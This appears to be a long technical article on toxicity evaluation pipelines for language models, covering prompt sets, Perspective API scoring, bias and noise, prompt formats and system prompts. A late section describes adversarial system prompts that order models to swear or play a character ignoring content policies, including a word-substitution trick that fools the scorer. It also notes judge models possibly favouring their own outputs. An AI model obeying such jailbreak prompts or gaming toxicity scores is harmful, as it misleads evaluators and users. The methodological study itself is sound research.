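# Toxicity evaluation pipelines for language models: inference, automated scoring, statistical analysis and the errors of each stage

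## What a toxicity benchmark measures and how its stages fit together

A toxicity benchmark measures how often a language model writes abusive text and how severe that text is. In the first stage, inference, the tester gives the model a fixed list of inputs (the prompt set) and stores the text it writes after each one (the continuation). An automated scorer, which may be a classifier, a commercial service or a second language model acting as judge, then assigns each continuation a toxicity score, usually from 0 to 1. Finally, the tester averages the scores or calculates the share above a threshold, called the toxic rate. Testers usually use these results to compare models, often a base model, which has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, and an aligned model, which is the same model after further training or another intervention meant to improve its behaviour.

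The best-known benchmark of this kind is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It uses about 100,000 sentence openings from English web text as prompts for models such as GPT-2. Each model generates 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (word pieces) long, and the threshold for toxicity is a score of 0.5. Much later work keeps these settings.

### What counts as toxic

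Gehman and colleagues took their toxicity scores and definition from Perspective API, a free service run by the Google unit Jigsaw and due to close at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition suits newspaper comment pages, which Jigsaw had in mind. It fits a language model less well, because a model finishing half a sentence is not in a discussion that anyone could leave.

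Even for comments, Perspective's scores do not quite match its definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while the instructions to annotators let either one justify the label. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. A high score is therefore best read as a sign that a text resembles those Jigsaw's annotators marked as rude or off-putting.

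Hate speech differs from toxicity in that it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. An insult like "You're an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. Hate speech can also contain no rude words, as when someone calmly asserts that a whole ethnic group is lazy. Perspective API has a separate score for identity attacks, but papers commonly keep only the general toxicity score, and some then present it as a measure of hate speech or of safety in general. Some definitions of toxicity are broader. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, includes hateful content and incitement to violence in toxicity.

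Toxicity also doesn't cover whether a model helps with a harmful request. Polite instructions for forging a prescription can score close to zero, while a refusal that insults the user can score high.

### One prompt from start to finish

In an invented example, prompt 412 in a set of 1,000 is "The neighbour's dog barked all night, so in the morning I". The base model and the aligned model each write two continuations. In one of the base model's continuations, the narrator calls the neighbour an idiot who couldn't keep a goldfish alive. The other three continuations are about earplugs, coffee and a polite knock on the door. The table shows the kind of row a careful tester would save at each stage, with made-up values.

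| Stage | Row saved |
|---|---|
| Prompt record | prompt 412; its text; where it came from; version of the prompt set |
| Stored continuation | prompt 412; base model; sample 1; exact input string; sampling settings and random seed; "told him he was an idiot who couldn't keep a goldfish alive" |
| Stored score | prompt 412; base model; sample 1; scorer and version; date; full response; toxicity score 0.62 |
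| Prompt-level difference | prompt 412; base mean 0.35 (from 0.62 and 0.08); aligned mean 0.05 (from 0.04 and 0.06); difference −0.30 |
| Final estimate | 1,000 prompts; mean difference −0.03; its standard error; version of the analysis code |

Inference produces four rows for this prompt, one per continuation, and scoring adds four more. If the scorer is Perspective API, the score is in the response field `attributeScores.TOXICITY.summaryScore.value`, according to Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. Saving the whole response adds little overhead.

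The prompt-level difference depends on how the tester summarises the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, one of the base model's two continuations counts as toxic and neither of the aligned model's does, so the same four scores give a difference of −0.5 instead of −0.30. The difference also depends on chance, because it would have been −0.03 if the base model had written two continuations like its second.

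### Why the stages should be separate programs

Inference, scoring and analysis can run as separate programs, each reading one file and writing another, because each row includes the identifiers of the row it came from. A tester can try a new scorer by running it on the stored continuations, and can change the threshold or the error bars by rerunning only the analysis.

A single script that generates, scores and averages makes it harder to compare scorers and to fix mistakes in the analysis. Sampling is random, so rerunning the script with a new scorer also produces new text, and the tester cannot tell which of the two changed the toxic rate. Rerunning is also slow. Perspective API's free tier accepts one request a second, so scoring 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from two models takes 50,000 requests, or about 14 hours. If the scores are saved separately, the tester can fix a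 mistake in the averaging code without repeating those requests.

A replication from May 2026 shows the layout at small scale. Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, retested DExperts, a method that steers a model while it writes. At each step GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next token. Two further copies of GPT-2 do the same, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. DExperts then combines the three:

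$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\alpha$, set to 1.5, controls the steering strength. If the anti-expert assigns a word four times the probability that the expert does, the word's weight falls by a factor of $4^{1.5}$, or eight.

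The pipeline had five steps. The three researchers divided the prompts among themselves by index number, generated one continuation of up to 20 tokens for each, sent the continuations to Perspective API, saved the prompts, continuations, raw API responses and metadata in JSON files, and computed the statistics from those files. A cache kept the program from sending the same request twice. The toxic rate was 4.2 per cent for plain GPT-2 and 0.0 per cent with DExperts. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the version used has 117 million parameters, so these figures don't apply to current models.

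Surana and colleagues describe the generation settings as identical in the two conditions, but they list a repetition penalty of 1.2, which discourages the model from reusing words, only for DExperts. That penalty may account for some of the fall from 4.2 per cent. Rescoring the stored texts cannot separate its effect from that of DExperts; that would require a new run of plain GPT-2 with the penalty switched on. They also tested a subset of the prompts without giving its size, which matters because zero toxic texts out of 200 is a much weaker finding than zero out of 20,000.

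### The alignment effect as a quantity to estimate

What a tester wants from all this is the alignment effect: the aligned model's toxicity minus the base model's on the same prompts, so that a negative number is a reduction. It helps to write it down as an estimand, the statistician's word for the quantity a study is trying to learn, as opposed to the number the study happens to produce:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tau_i^{A}-\tau_i^{B}\right)$$

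$N$ is the number of prompts. $\tau_i^{A}$ is the average toxicity of everything the aligned model could write for prompt $i$ under the chosen settings, as careful human readers would judge it using the chosen definition. $\tau_i^{B}$ is the same average for the base model. These averages can't be observed directly, so the pipeline estimates them from a few samples generated at inference, each judged approximately by the scorer. The −0.30 for the barking dog is a rough estimate of one term.

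The formula requires toxic rates for both models on the same prompts. Surana and colleagues also ran DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of veiled hate speech, and found a toxic rate of 1.5 per cent, which they describe as a loss of robustness compared with the 0.0 per cent on ordinary web prompts. They did not run plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, where it might have scored 2 per cent or 20 per cent, so the alignment effect on those prompts cannot be calculated.

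The formula also does not specify what "the aligned model" includes. It could mean only the changed weights (the numbers a model learns in training), with both models receiving identical input. It could also mean the whole deployed system, including its chat format, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) and any filters. DExperts does not change GPT-2's weights, so the entire fall to 0.0 per cent comes from the system around them.

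An early experiment at Anthropic shows how much these readings can differ. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In one condition, they placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite assistant before each prompt and left the weights unchanged. In another, they used context distillation, which changes the weights by training the model to behave as if those conversations were there. On non-toxic prompts, adding the conversations lowered average toxicity about as much as the training did.

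The comparison with the base model was confounded, however. The base model received only the opening of a sentence, whereas the prompted and distilled models received it inside a short dialogue in which the user asks for help completing the sentence in a non-toxic way. The reduction measured for the distilled model therefore combines the effect of its new weights with the effect of that request. This is a fair test of a system that always sends such a request, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the weights alone.

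Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights and different safeguards, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the safeguards. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Testers therefore have to omit such instructions when measuring the effect of the weights and include them when measuring what users will encounter.

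### Bias, noise and which model they fall on

The measured difference departs from $\Delta$ for two kinds of reason. Noise is error that averages out with more data of the right kind. More continuations per prompt reduce the luck of the draw within a prompt, and more prompts reduce the luck of which prompts ended up in the set; a thousand continuations about the barking dog do nothing for the latter. Bias is error that stays however much data the tester collects. Roughly,

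$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + (e_A - e_B) + \text{noise}$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured difference and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the biases in the measured toxicity of the aligned and the base model, from whatever stage they arise.

If a scorer adds 0.05 to every text's score, $e_A$ and $e_B$ are equal and the error cancels. This is a major advantage of comparing two models over reporting one. But the same flaw in the scorer can produce different errors for the two models. Suppose the true toxic rates are 6 per cent for the base model and 2 per cent for the aligned one, and the scorer misses half of all toxic texts from each. The measured rates are then 3 and 1 per cent, so the measured reduction is two percentage points instead of four.

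Errors that affect only one model are worse, because they can make two equally toxic models appear different. If a base model and its aligned version both produce toxic text 4 per cent of the time, but the scorer catches all of the base model's toxic texts and only half of the aligned model's, alignment will appear to have halved toxicity.

Askell and colleagues found a one-sided error of this sort at the inference stage. After finishing the sentence, their prompted and distilled models tended to write the user's reply as well, typically a cheerful thank-you. This pleasant extra text lowered the toxicity scores more than the alignment methods themselves did. The researchers blocked the tokens that begin such a reply and reported the results without these replies.

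It is sometimes hard to rule out that scoring errors favour one of the models being compared. DExperts trained its expert and anti-expert on comments from a Jigsaw data set, and Jigsaw also built the scorer, Perspective API. Abuse that Jigsaw's labels miss can therefore escape both the steering and the scoring, and only the steered model has been pushed towards text that those labels count as non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts as an example of circular evaluation for this reason. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the judge instead of Perspective API, but Claude Haiku is also one of the four models it tests. If Claude Haiku scores text in its own style more leniently, the error favours it over the other three.

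### What developers report now

Sentence completion suited models that could only continue text. Current models answer requests and act on them, and their developers' safety documents mostly report whether a reply breaks a content policy. The main figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions stay within policy. OpenAI measures it on conversations picked because earlier models had handled them poorly, and runs the test without system-level safeguards, so the result describes the model more than the product. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether the model will help with serious crimes. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a 0.10 per cent change in an automated content-safety score from the previous model.

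Several developers also report how often their models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI and Google do this, as does Anthropic for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. A sentence-completion benchmark has no such measure, so a model that always returned an empty string would get a perfect score.

These documents treat rudeness and hate as one category among many. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* has a row for hate in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.982 and the smaller Luna 0.965, where higher is better. One failure and two failures among 57 conversations would give those figures, so the gap may come from a single conversation. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its documents because policies, graders and data sets all change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* uses a paired test to mark which changes from the previous model were statistically significant. All of these comparisons are between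 a model and its predecessor. None includes a base model before alignment, so they do not estimate $\Delta$.

The figure closest to an everyday toxic rate comes from a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. To compare the model with GPT-5.5, OpenAI used simulations of both rather than real traffic, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both results. At 8.6 in 100,000, a set of 1,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use would most likely produce no harassment. Toxic text is also scarce on the web, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately included a much higher proportion of toxic sentences in their prompt set than the web contains.

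## The prompt set: where prompts come from and how their mix sets the result

RealToxicityPrompts has a high share of toxic sentences because of how Gehman and colleagues sampled the web. They took the OpenWebText Corpus, about eight million English documents that Reddit users had linked to, and split it into sentences. They dropped sentences shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, scored the rest with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on). After sampling, they cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as a human-written continuation, and scored each half separately. After final filtering, 99,442 prompts remained by Surana and colleagues' count, with an average length of about 12 tokens.

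Half of the chosen sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, compared with only 2.1 per cent of the documents in the corpus. The prompts are milder than the full sentences, because the offensive words are usually in only one half. About 22,000 prompts are toxic on their own and 77,000 are not. About 50,000 of the original sentences were toxic, so at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, more than a third, must be the openings of toxic sentences. Many of these prompts therefore differ from typical harmless text. Gehman and colleagues noticed that some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce highly toxic text stop at an opening quotation mark or after words like "full of".

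This affects comparisons with human writing. The human continuations have an average toxicity score of 0.38, against 0.29 for the prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, attributes the surprisingly toxic human continuations of mild prompts to the sampling strategy. A model that scores lower than the human continuations on these prompts is being compared with sentences that Gehman and colleagues chose partly for their toxicity.

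### Selection by the scorer that later grades the output

The sentences were selected by their Perspective API scores, and the standard protocol also uses Perspective to score what the models write. Text that Perspective overrates is therefore over-represented in the upper bands. Gehman and colleagues found that a prompt's toxicity score rises with the likelihood that it is in African American English (a correlation of 0.16), which fits earlier evidence that Perspective wrongly flags this dialect. If a model continues in the same dialect, Perspective will overrate its output too. If the base model follows the prompt's style more closely than the aligned model does, this error inflates the base model's score more, and alignment appears to reduce toxicity more than it does.

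Perspective often gives veiled hate a low score, so it lands in the lower bands among a vast amount of harmless text, and few such sentences reach the prompt set. Perspective may also score veiled hate in the models' replies too low. The sorting into four bands is itself out of date. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, only about 5,000 were still in the top band.

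Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to collect veiled toxicity. They gave GPT-3 a few sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either all hateful or all benign, and had it write more like them. The dataset has 274,186 statements. About half are hateful, and 98.2 per cent of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. Each statement's label comes from the examples in its prompt, so it can be wrong, but annotators who checked a sample judged 94.5 per cent of the statements labelled toxic to be hate speech.

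For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers also let a classifier, HateBERT, influence the choice of each word:

$$\log p(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) \propto \lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is GPT-3's probability for the next word, $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability for a chosen label, and both weights are 0.5. The chosen label was "benign" when the examples were hateful and "toxic" when they were benign. This part of ToxiGen therefore contains a lot of text that HateBERT misclassifies, so HateBERT would be a poor grader for continuations that closely resemble that text.

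ToxiGen was intended mainly for training classifiers, and chat models can score so low on it that an effect of alignment is hard to measure. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave ToxiGen's hateful statements to five chat models from 2023 and 2024 and found toxic rates of 0 to 1.5 per cent. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a lower rate than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0 against 1.4 per cent), but a higher one on the non-toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts (1.9 against 0.5 per cent). The two benchmarks use different scorers, so the prompts may not fully explain the reversal.

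### Other languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. The researchers kept the four toxicity bands and Perspective API but halved whole documents instead of sentences, so their prompts average about 400 tokens. They describe the prompts as naturally occurring, and most are. However, one of their sources, the web corpus mC4, had already dropped pages containing words on a blocklist, and in nine languages fewer than one text in 10,000 was toxic. To fill the upper bands, they machine-translated about 70,000 toxic texts into those languages. These translations make up 16.8 per cent of the whole set and nearly a third of the prompts in the nine languages. Comparing toxic with non-toxic prompts in those languages, which include Czech and Korean, therefore partly compares translated with original text.

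Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a subset of these prompts. The correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models with instruction tuning and 0.49 for those with preference training. On highly toxic prompts alone, it fell below 0.2 for the two tuned groups. The groups contain different models rather than matched pairs, but the pattern suggests that alignment matters most when the prompt is toxic. If so, adding toxic prompts to the set should increase the measured difference between a base model and an aligned one.

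The same training can have quite different measured effects on two prompt sets. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), further safety training on English data lowered a Llama 8B chat model's failure rate on English prompts from 2.31 to 0.48 per cent on RTP-LX, a multilingual offshoot of RealToxicityPrompts, and from 4.75 to 0.70 per cent on PolygloToxicityPrompts. The reductions were 1.8 and 4.1 percentage points.

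RTP-LX has about 1,000 prompts per language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that professionals translated most of them from RealToxicityPrompts and that others were written by hand to capture culture-specific insults. Even careful translation doesn't guarantee an equally toxic prompt. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares human toxicity labels, on a five-level scale, for 7,400 pairs of English items and their counterparts in other languages. The labels matched in 45.7 per cent of pairs and differed by two or more levels in 16.7 per cent, and the non-English labels were lower on average. However, each language had its own three annotators, so these figures reflect both changes made by translation and differences in what people find offensive.

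Machine translation can also raise scores. *Aya Model* (2024) translated non-toxic English prompts into 14 languages and scored the translations. German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese had about 5 per cent more toxic prompts than the other ten. The translations may have caused the difference, but the scorer may have contributed too, because Perspective API used separate models for German and Portuguese, according to Jain and colleagues.

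Translation can also remove prompts. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes an Arabic safety set that shrank because the translation model refused to translate some of the English prompts. If those were the most offensive ones, the Arabic set is milder than the English set, and a model could look safer in Arabic for that reason alone.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

Most prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are now of little use to a tester, because current models rarely write anything toxic in response. A tester could keep only the prompts that have drawn toxic text before. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 such prompts, for which each of five untuned models had produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more.

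Selecting prompts this way can cause regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when repeated. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing something toxic after each of 1,000 prompts. One continuation per prompt gives about 50 toxic texts. If the tester keeps only those 50 prompts, the recorded toxic rate on them is 100 per cent, but new continuations from the same model would be toxic only about 5 per cent of the time. If an aligned model with the same 5 per cent rate wrote the new continuations, the 95-point fall would look like an effect of alignment. Real prompts differ in how provocative they are, so the fall would normally be smaller, but part of it would still be due to chance.

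Selecting prompts after only a few runs each is unreliable. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for one model and from 84 to 290 for the other. Prompts that look harmless after five runs often do fail, but rarely. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses a more reliable procedure, running each of the first 1,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts 100 times on two models. Most of the prompts never produced toxic text, and the researchers kept those that did so most often.

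The tester can remove the luck by generating fresh continuations from both models after choosing the prompts and counting only those in the results. The prompts still won't be neutral, because they were chosen for GPT-2's failures, and a newer model with different weak spots will have an advantage on them.

### Small subsets and leaked prompts

Few testers run all 99,442 prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues note that HELM, a large public benchmark, uses 1,000 of them with five continuations each, while several papers on reducing toxicity use 10,000 non-toxic ones. A random 1,000 contains only about 220 toxic prompts. If 2 per cent of continuations are toxic, 1,000 prompts with one continuation each yield about 20 toxic texts, and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which is too large to compare two models that differ by half a point. Taking the first 1,000 prompts in the file instead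 of a random 1,000 may also bias the sample if the file has any meaningful order.

Public prompts also leak into training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon appear in code repositories, forums and derived data sets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training runs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds fine-tuning data as another route and notes that paraphrases and translations also count as contamination.

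If a toxicity benchmark's prompts leak into training data, they can exaggerate how much alignment reduces toxicity. The RealToxicityPrompts file stores every prompt with its original continuation, which is often toxic, so a base model that has memorised the file may reproduce the toxic text. An aligned model whose safety training paired the same prompts with polite replies may do better on them than on similar prompts it has never seen. The risk dates from the benchmark's creation, since Gehman and colleagues found at least 2.3 million documents shared between their source corpus and GPT-2's training data. One check is to build a small prompt set by the same method from pages published after both models' training ended, and see whether the difference in toxicity between the models is the same size.

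### How the mix changes a published result

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) gives rates for separate groups of prompts, so readers can see how the mix affects the result. Of its 2,400 prompts, 1,000 were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts. Another 1,000 from the same source scored above 0.75 for "severe toxicity", a separate Perspective API attribute. The other 400 came from a fairness benchmark, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Every model wrote one continuation per prompt, of up to 50 tokens, at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most likely next token. A RoBERTa classifier trained to detect hate speech scored the continuations, and those scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic.

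The table shows toxic rates (%) for small open models from 2023 and 2024, before and after their developers tuned them. The identity column pools the four groups of 100.

| Model | All prompts | Severe | Random | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 → 6.3 | 15.2 → 7.8 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 → 4.1 | 14.0 → 7.2 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 6.5 → 4.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 → 1.1 | 8.7 → 1.5 | 1.3 → 0.5 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
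| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 → 0.6 | 10.4 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 0.2 | 9.8 → 0.5 |

For Llama-2-7B, the overall share of toxic texts fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 70 texts out of 2,400. The severe prompts produced 74 fewer toxic texts and the identity prompts two fewer, while the random prompts produced six more. The overall reduction thus comes entirely from the severe prompts, which the researchers chose for being extreme.

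The overall effect is a weighted average of the effects in each group, or stratum:

$$\Delta = \sum_s w_s \Delta_s$$

where $w_s$ is the share of prompts in stratum $s$ and $\Delta_s$ is the alignment effect there. Changing the shares changes the answer, even though neither model writes a single new word:

| Mix of prompts | Base | Chat | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half severe, half random | 8.7 | 5.3 | −3.4 |
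| As tested (42% severe, 42% random, 17% identity) | 9.2 | 6.3 | −2.9 |
| Severe, random and the four identity groups equally | 10.6 | 9.1 | −1.5 |
| 10% severe, 90% random | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 2% severe, 98% random | 2.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Random only | 2.2 | 2.8 | +0.6 |

On a mix of severe and random prompts, chat tuning appears to have made Llama-2-7B slightly more toxic if fewer than 7.5 per cent of the prompts are severe, and less toxic if more are.

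That apparent harm may be noise, since it rests on 28 toxic texts against 22. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, which is more than the 0.6-point rise. But both models answered the same prompts, so the correct standard error depends on how often the same prompt produced toxic text from both, which can't be worked out from the published totals. The other three models all improved on the random prompts, which also suggests chance. But Gugg and colleagues used a different scorer and still found that Llama-2-7B-Chat had the highest toxic rate of their five models on non-toxic prompts, so the rise could be a real effect specific to this model. The fall on the severe prompts is about five standard errors, so it is much less likely to be noise.

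Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues tested versions of these models that other developers had tuned further. SauerkrautLM, a variant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adapted to German, had almost the same overall rate as the original (4.0 against 4.1 per cent), but its rate was lower on severe prompts (5.7 against 7.2 per cent) and higher on random ones (1.8 against 1.0 per cent). Using a Bayesian analysis, the researchers found a credible difference on the severe prompts but not overall.

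Some changes are large enough to show in every stratum. Hawkins and colleagues trained the tuned Gemma-2B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The model's toxicity rate rose from 1.5 to 14.6 per cent on severe prompts and from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent on random ones. Both new rates are well above the base model's, although Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text.

### What the average can stand for

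An average over RealToxicityPrompts describes how a system completes English sentences from web pages that were popular on Reddit before 2020. Perspective API scored about half of those sentences as toxic. Gehman and colleagues had autocomplete in mind, but an autocomplete service would rarely receive so much abusive text. The random prompts in the Hawkins experiment come from the same pool, which has a high share of toxic sentences, so even the bottom row of the table above doesn't estimate toxicity in ordinary use. The full set of 2,400 prompts doesn't represent any natural population, because the researchers fixed the size of each group.

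Jain and colleagues found that prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, drew less toxicity than their own web-text prompts, and they acknowledge that web text may not represent how people use language models. Subject matter also affects the result. Gugg and colleagues measured lower toxicity rates after rewriting RealToxicityPrompts for settings such as finance and sport.

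Enriched prompts are still useful as a stress test if the tester reports each stratum separately. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, did so for Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, using prompts from the DecodingTrust benchmark. Measured toxicity was lower in the instruct version, falling from 98.75 to 62.79 per cent on toxic prompts and from 20.33 to 2.58 per cent on non-toxic ones. The drop was larger in percentage points on toxic prompts (36 against 18), but proportionally larger on non-toxic prompts (87 per cent against 36). A single average would have hidden this difference. The levels need caution, because the paper describes them as average scores, and an average cannot exceed the expected maximum score, which it reports as 0.84 for the same texts. They look more like the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.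 Hawkins and colleagues tested the same two models and found at most 14 per cent on their severe prompts, with a different scorer and one continuation per prompt.

When results are reported by stratum, readers can weight them to fit their own use. This works only if the prompts in each stratum resemble the ones the system will receive. A "non-toxic" prompt that breaks off just before an insult, for example, is a poor substitute for a question about a train timetable. The weighted estimate can also be imprecise. In the mix with 98 per cent random prompts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the random stratum, so adding severe prompts leaves the standard error at about 0.7 points. Halving it would take about 4,000 random prompts instead of 1,000.

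## Inference: prompt format, decoding settings and run-to-run variation

Two models tested on the same prompt set can receive different inputs, because the tester's program usually wraps each prompt in other text. This text may include a chat template (special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends), a system prompt and a task instruction such as "Complete the following sentence". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the program picks one. This process repeats until the model produces an end marker, a stop rule applies or the text reaches the length limit. The program may then trim the text before storing it.

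Any of these choices can change the measured toxicity. In the table, a "one-sided" error affects only one of the two models, or affects one much more than the other, so subtracting their toxic rates doesn't remove it.

| Choice | Usual error in a comparison of base and aligned model |
|---|---|
| Chat template | One-sided if only the aligned model gets it |
| System prompt | One-sided if only one model gets it; a shared one can still affect the two unequally |
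| Task instruction | One-sided in practice, because the aligned model follows instructions better |
| Temperature and top-p | Noise from random sampling; shared bias if the settings differ from those in real use; one-sided if the two models run on different settings |
| Number of samples | Noise, which shrinks as the number grows |
| Length limit | Shared bias; partly one-sided if the aligned model spends tokens on a preamble |
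| Stop rule | One-sided, usually on the base model, which tends to run on |
| Quantisation (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits) | Shared bias if it applies to both models; one-sided if it applies to one or weakens safety training |
| Post-processing | One-sided if the trimming rule suits only one model's output |

### A bare sentence for one model and a chat template for the other

The most serious of these errors occurs when the base model gets a bare sentence opening and the aligned model gets the same words inside a chat template. For prompt 412, the base model receives "The neighbour's dog barked all night, so in the morning I" and continues the story. The aligned model receives those words between a marker that opens the user's turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so they look like an unfinished message. A likely reply is "It looks like your message was cut off. What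 did you do in the morning?", which would score close to zero.

An aligned model's score inside its chat template describes the chat product rather than the weights, because the same model might well write an insult if it were continuing a bare sentence. Suppose the base model's toxic rate on bare sentences is 4 per cent, and the aligned model's is 3 per cent on bare sentences and 0.5 per cent inside its template. Comparing each model in its usual format gives a reduction of 3.5 percentage points, but the reduction is only 1 point when both models are given bare sentences.

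Formatting can affect results more than the intervention under test. Askell and colleagues found that small format changes altered accuracy much more than their alignment prompt did on Lambada, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Lambada measures accuracy rather than toxicity, but the toxicity of a model's output also depends on its next-token probabilities.

No prompt format is equally familiar to a base model and an aligned model. The aligned model's safety training used chat format, so it may have less effect when the prompt is a bare sentence. The base model may never have been trained on a chat template's markers, and may write both sides of the conversation. Askell and colleagues excluded models without a prompt from their human preference tests because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or stop where they should.

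A tester can also put the sentence opening at the start of the assistant's turn, so that the aligned model continues the text instead of replying to it, though some hosted services don't allow this. If the tester has the weights, the most informative plan is to run both models on bare sentences, run the aligned model again in its normal template, and report the two results separately.

### How a system prompt can reverse the result

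The wording of a system prompt can determine which of two models looks more toxic, even when both models get the same prompt. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, asked for completions of about 150 words and scored the final answers with Perspective API.

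The study used three kinds of system prompt. Benign prompts were neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant." Non-toxic prompts prohibited toxic content, and adversarial prompts demanded it, for example by ordering the model to swear or to play a character who ignores content policies. The table gives the percentage of answers scoring 0.5 or more for some of the pairs tested, all small open models.

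| Chat model → reasoning model | Benign | Adversarial | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → s1.1-7B | 28.3 → 40.3 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 21.5 → 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → s1.1-14B | 21.3 → 44.8 | 67.2 → 67.3 | 10.2 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.3 → 7.7 | 63.9 → 49.2 | 21.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.2 → 12.6 | 3.8 → 54.2 | 1.0 → 6.5 |

s1.1-7B was 12 percentage points more toxic than its chat counterpart under benign prompts but 13 points less toxic under adversarial ones. This may be because system prompts of any kind affect s1.1-7B less. Its toxicity rate stayed between 39 and 51 per cent, while the chat model's ranged from 21 to 64. The smaller s1.1-1.5B varied even less, from 39 to 45 per cent. A low rate under adversarial prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has better values or stronger safeguards, since the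 model may be less responsive to instructions in general, including instructions to behave well.

One of the adversarial prompts can also mislead the scorer. It describes a universe in which "kill" means "the" and "idiot" means "a", and tells the model to repeat the user's words in that language. A harmless sentence would then be full of words that Perspective API associates with abuse.

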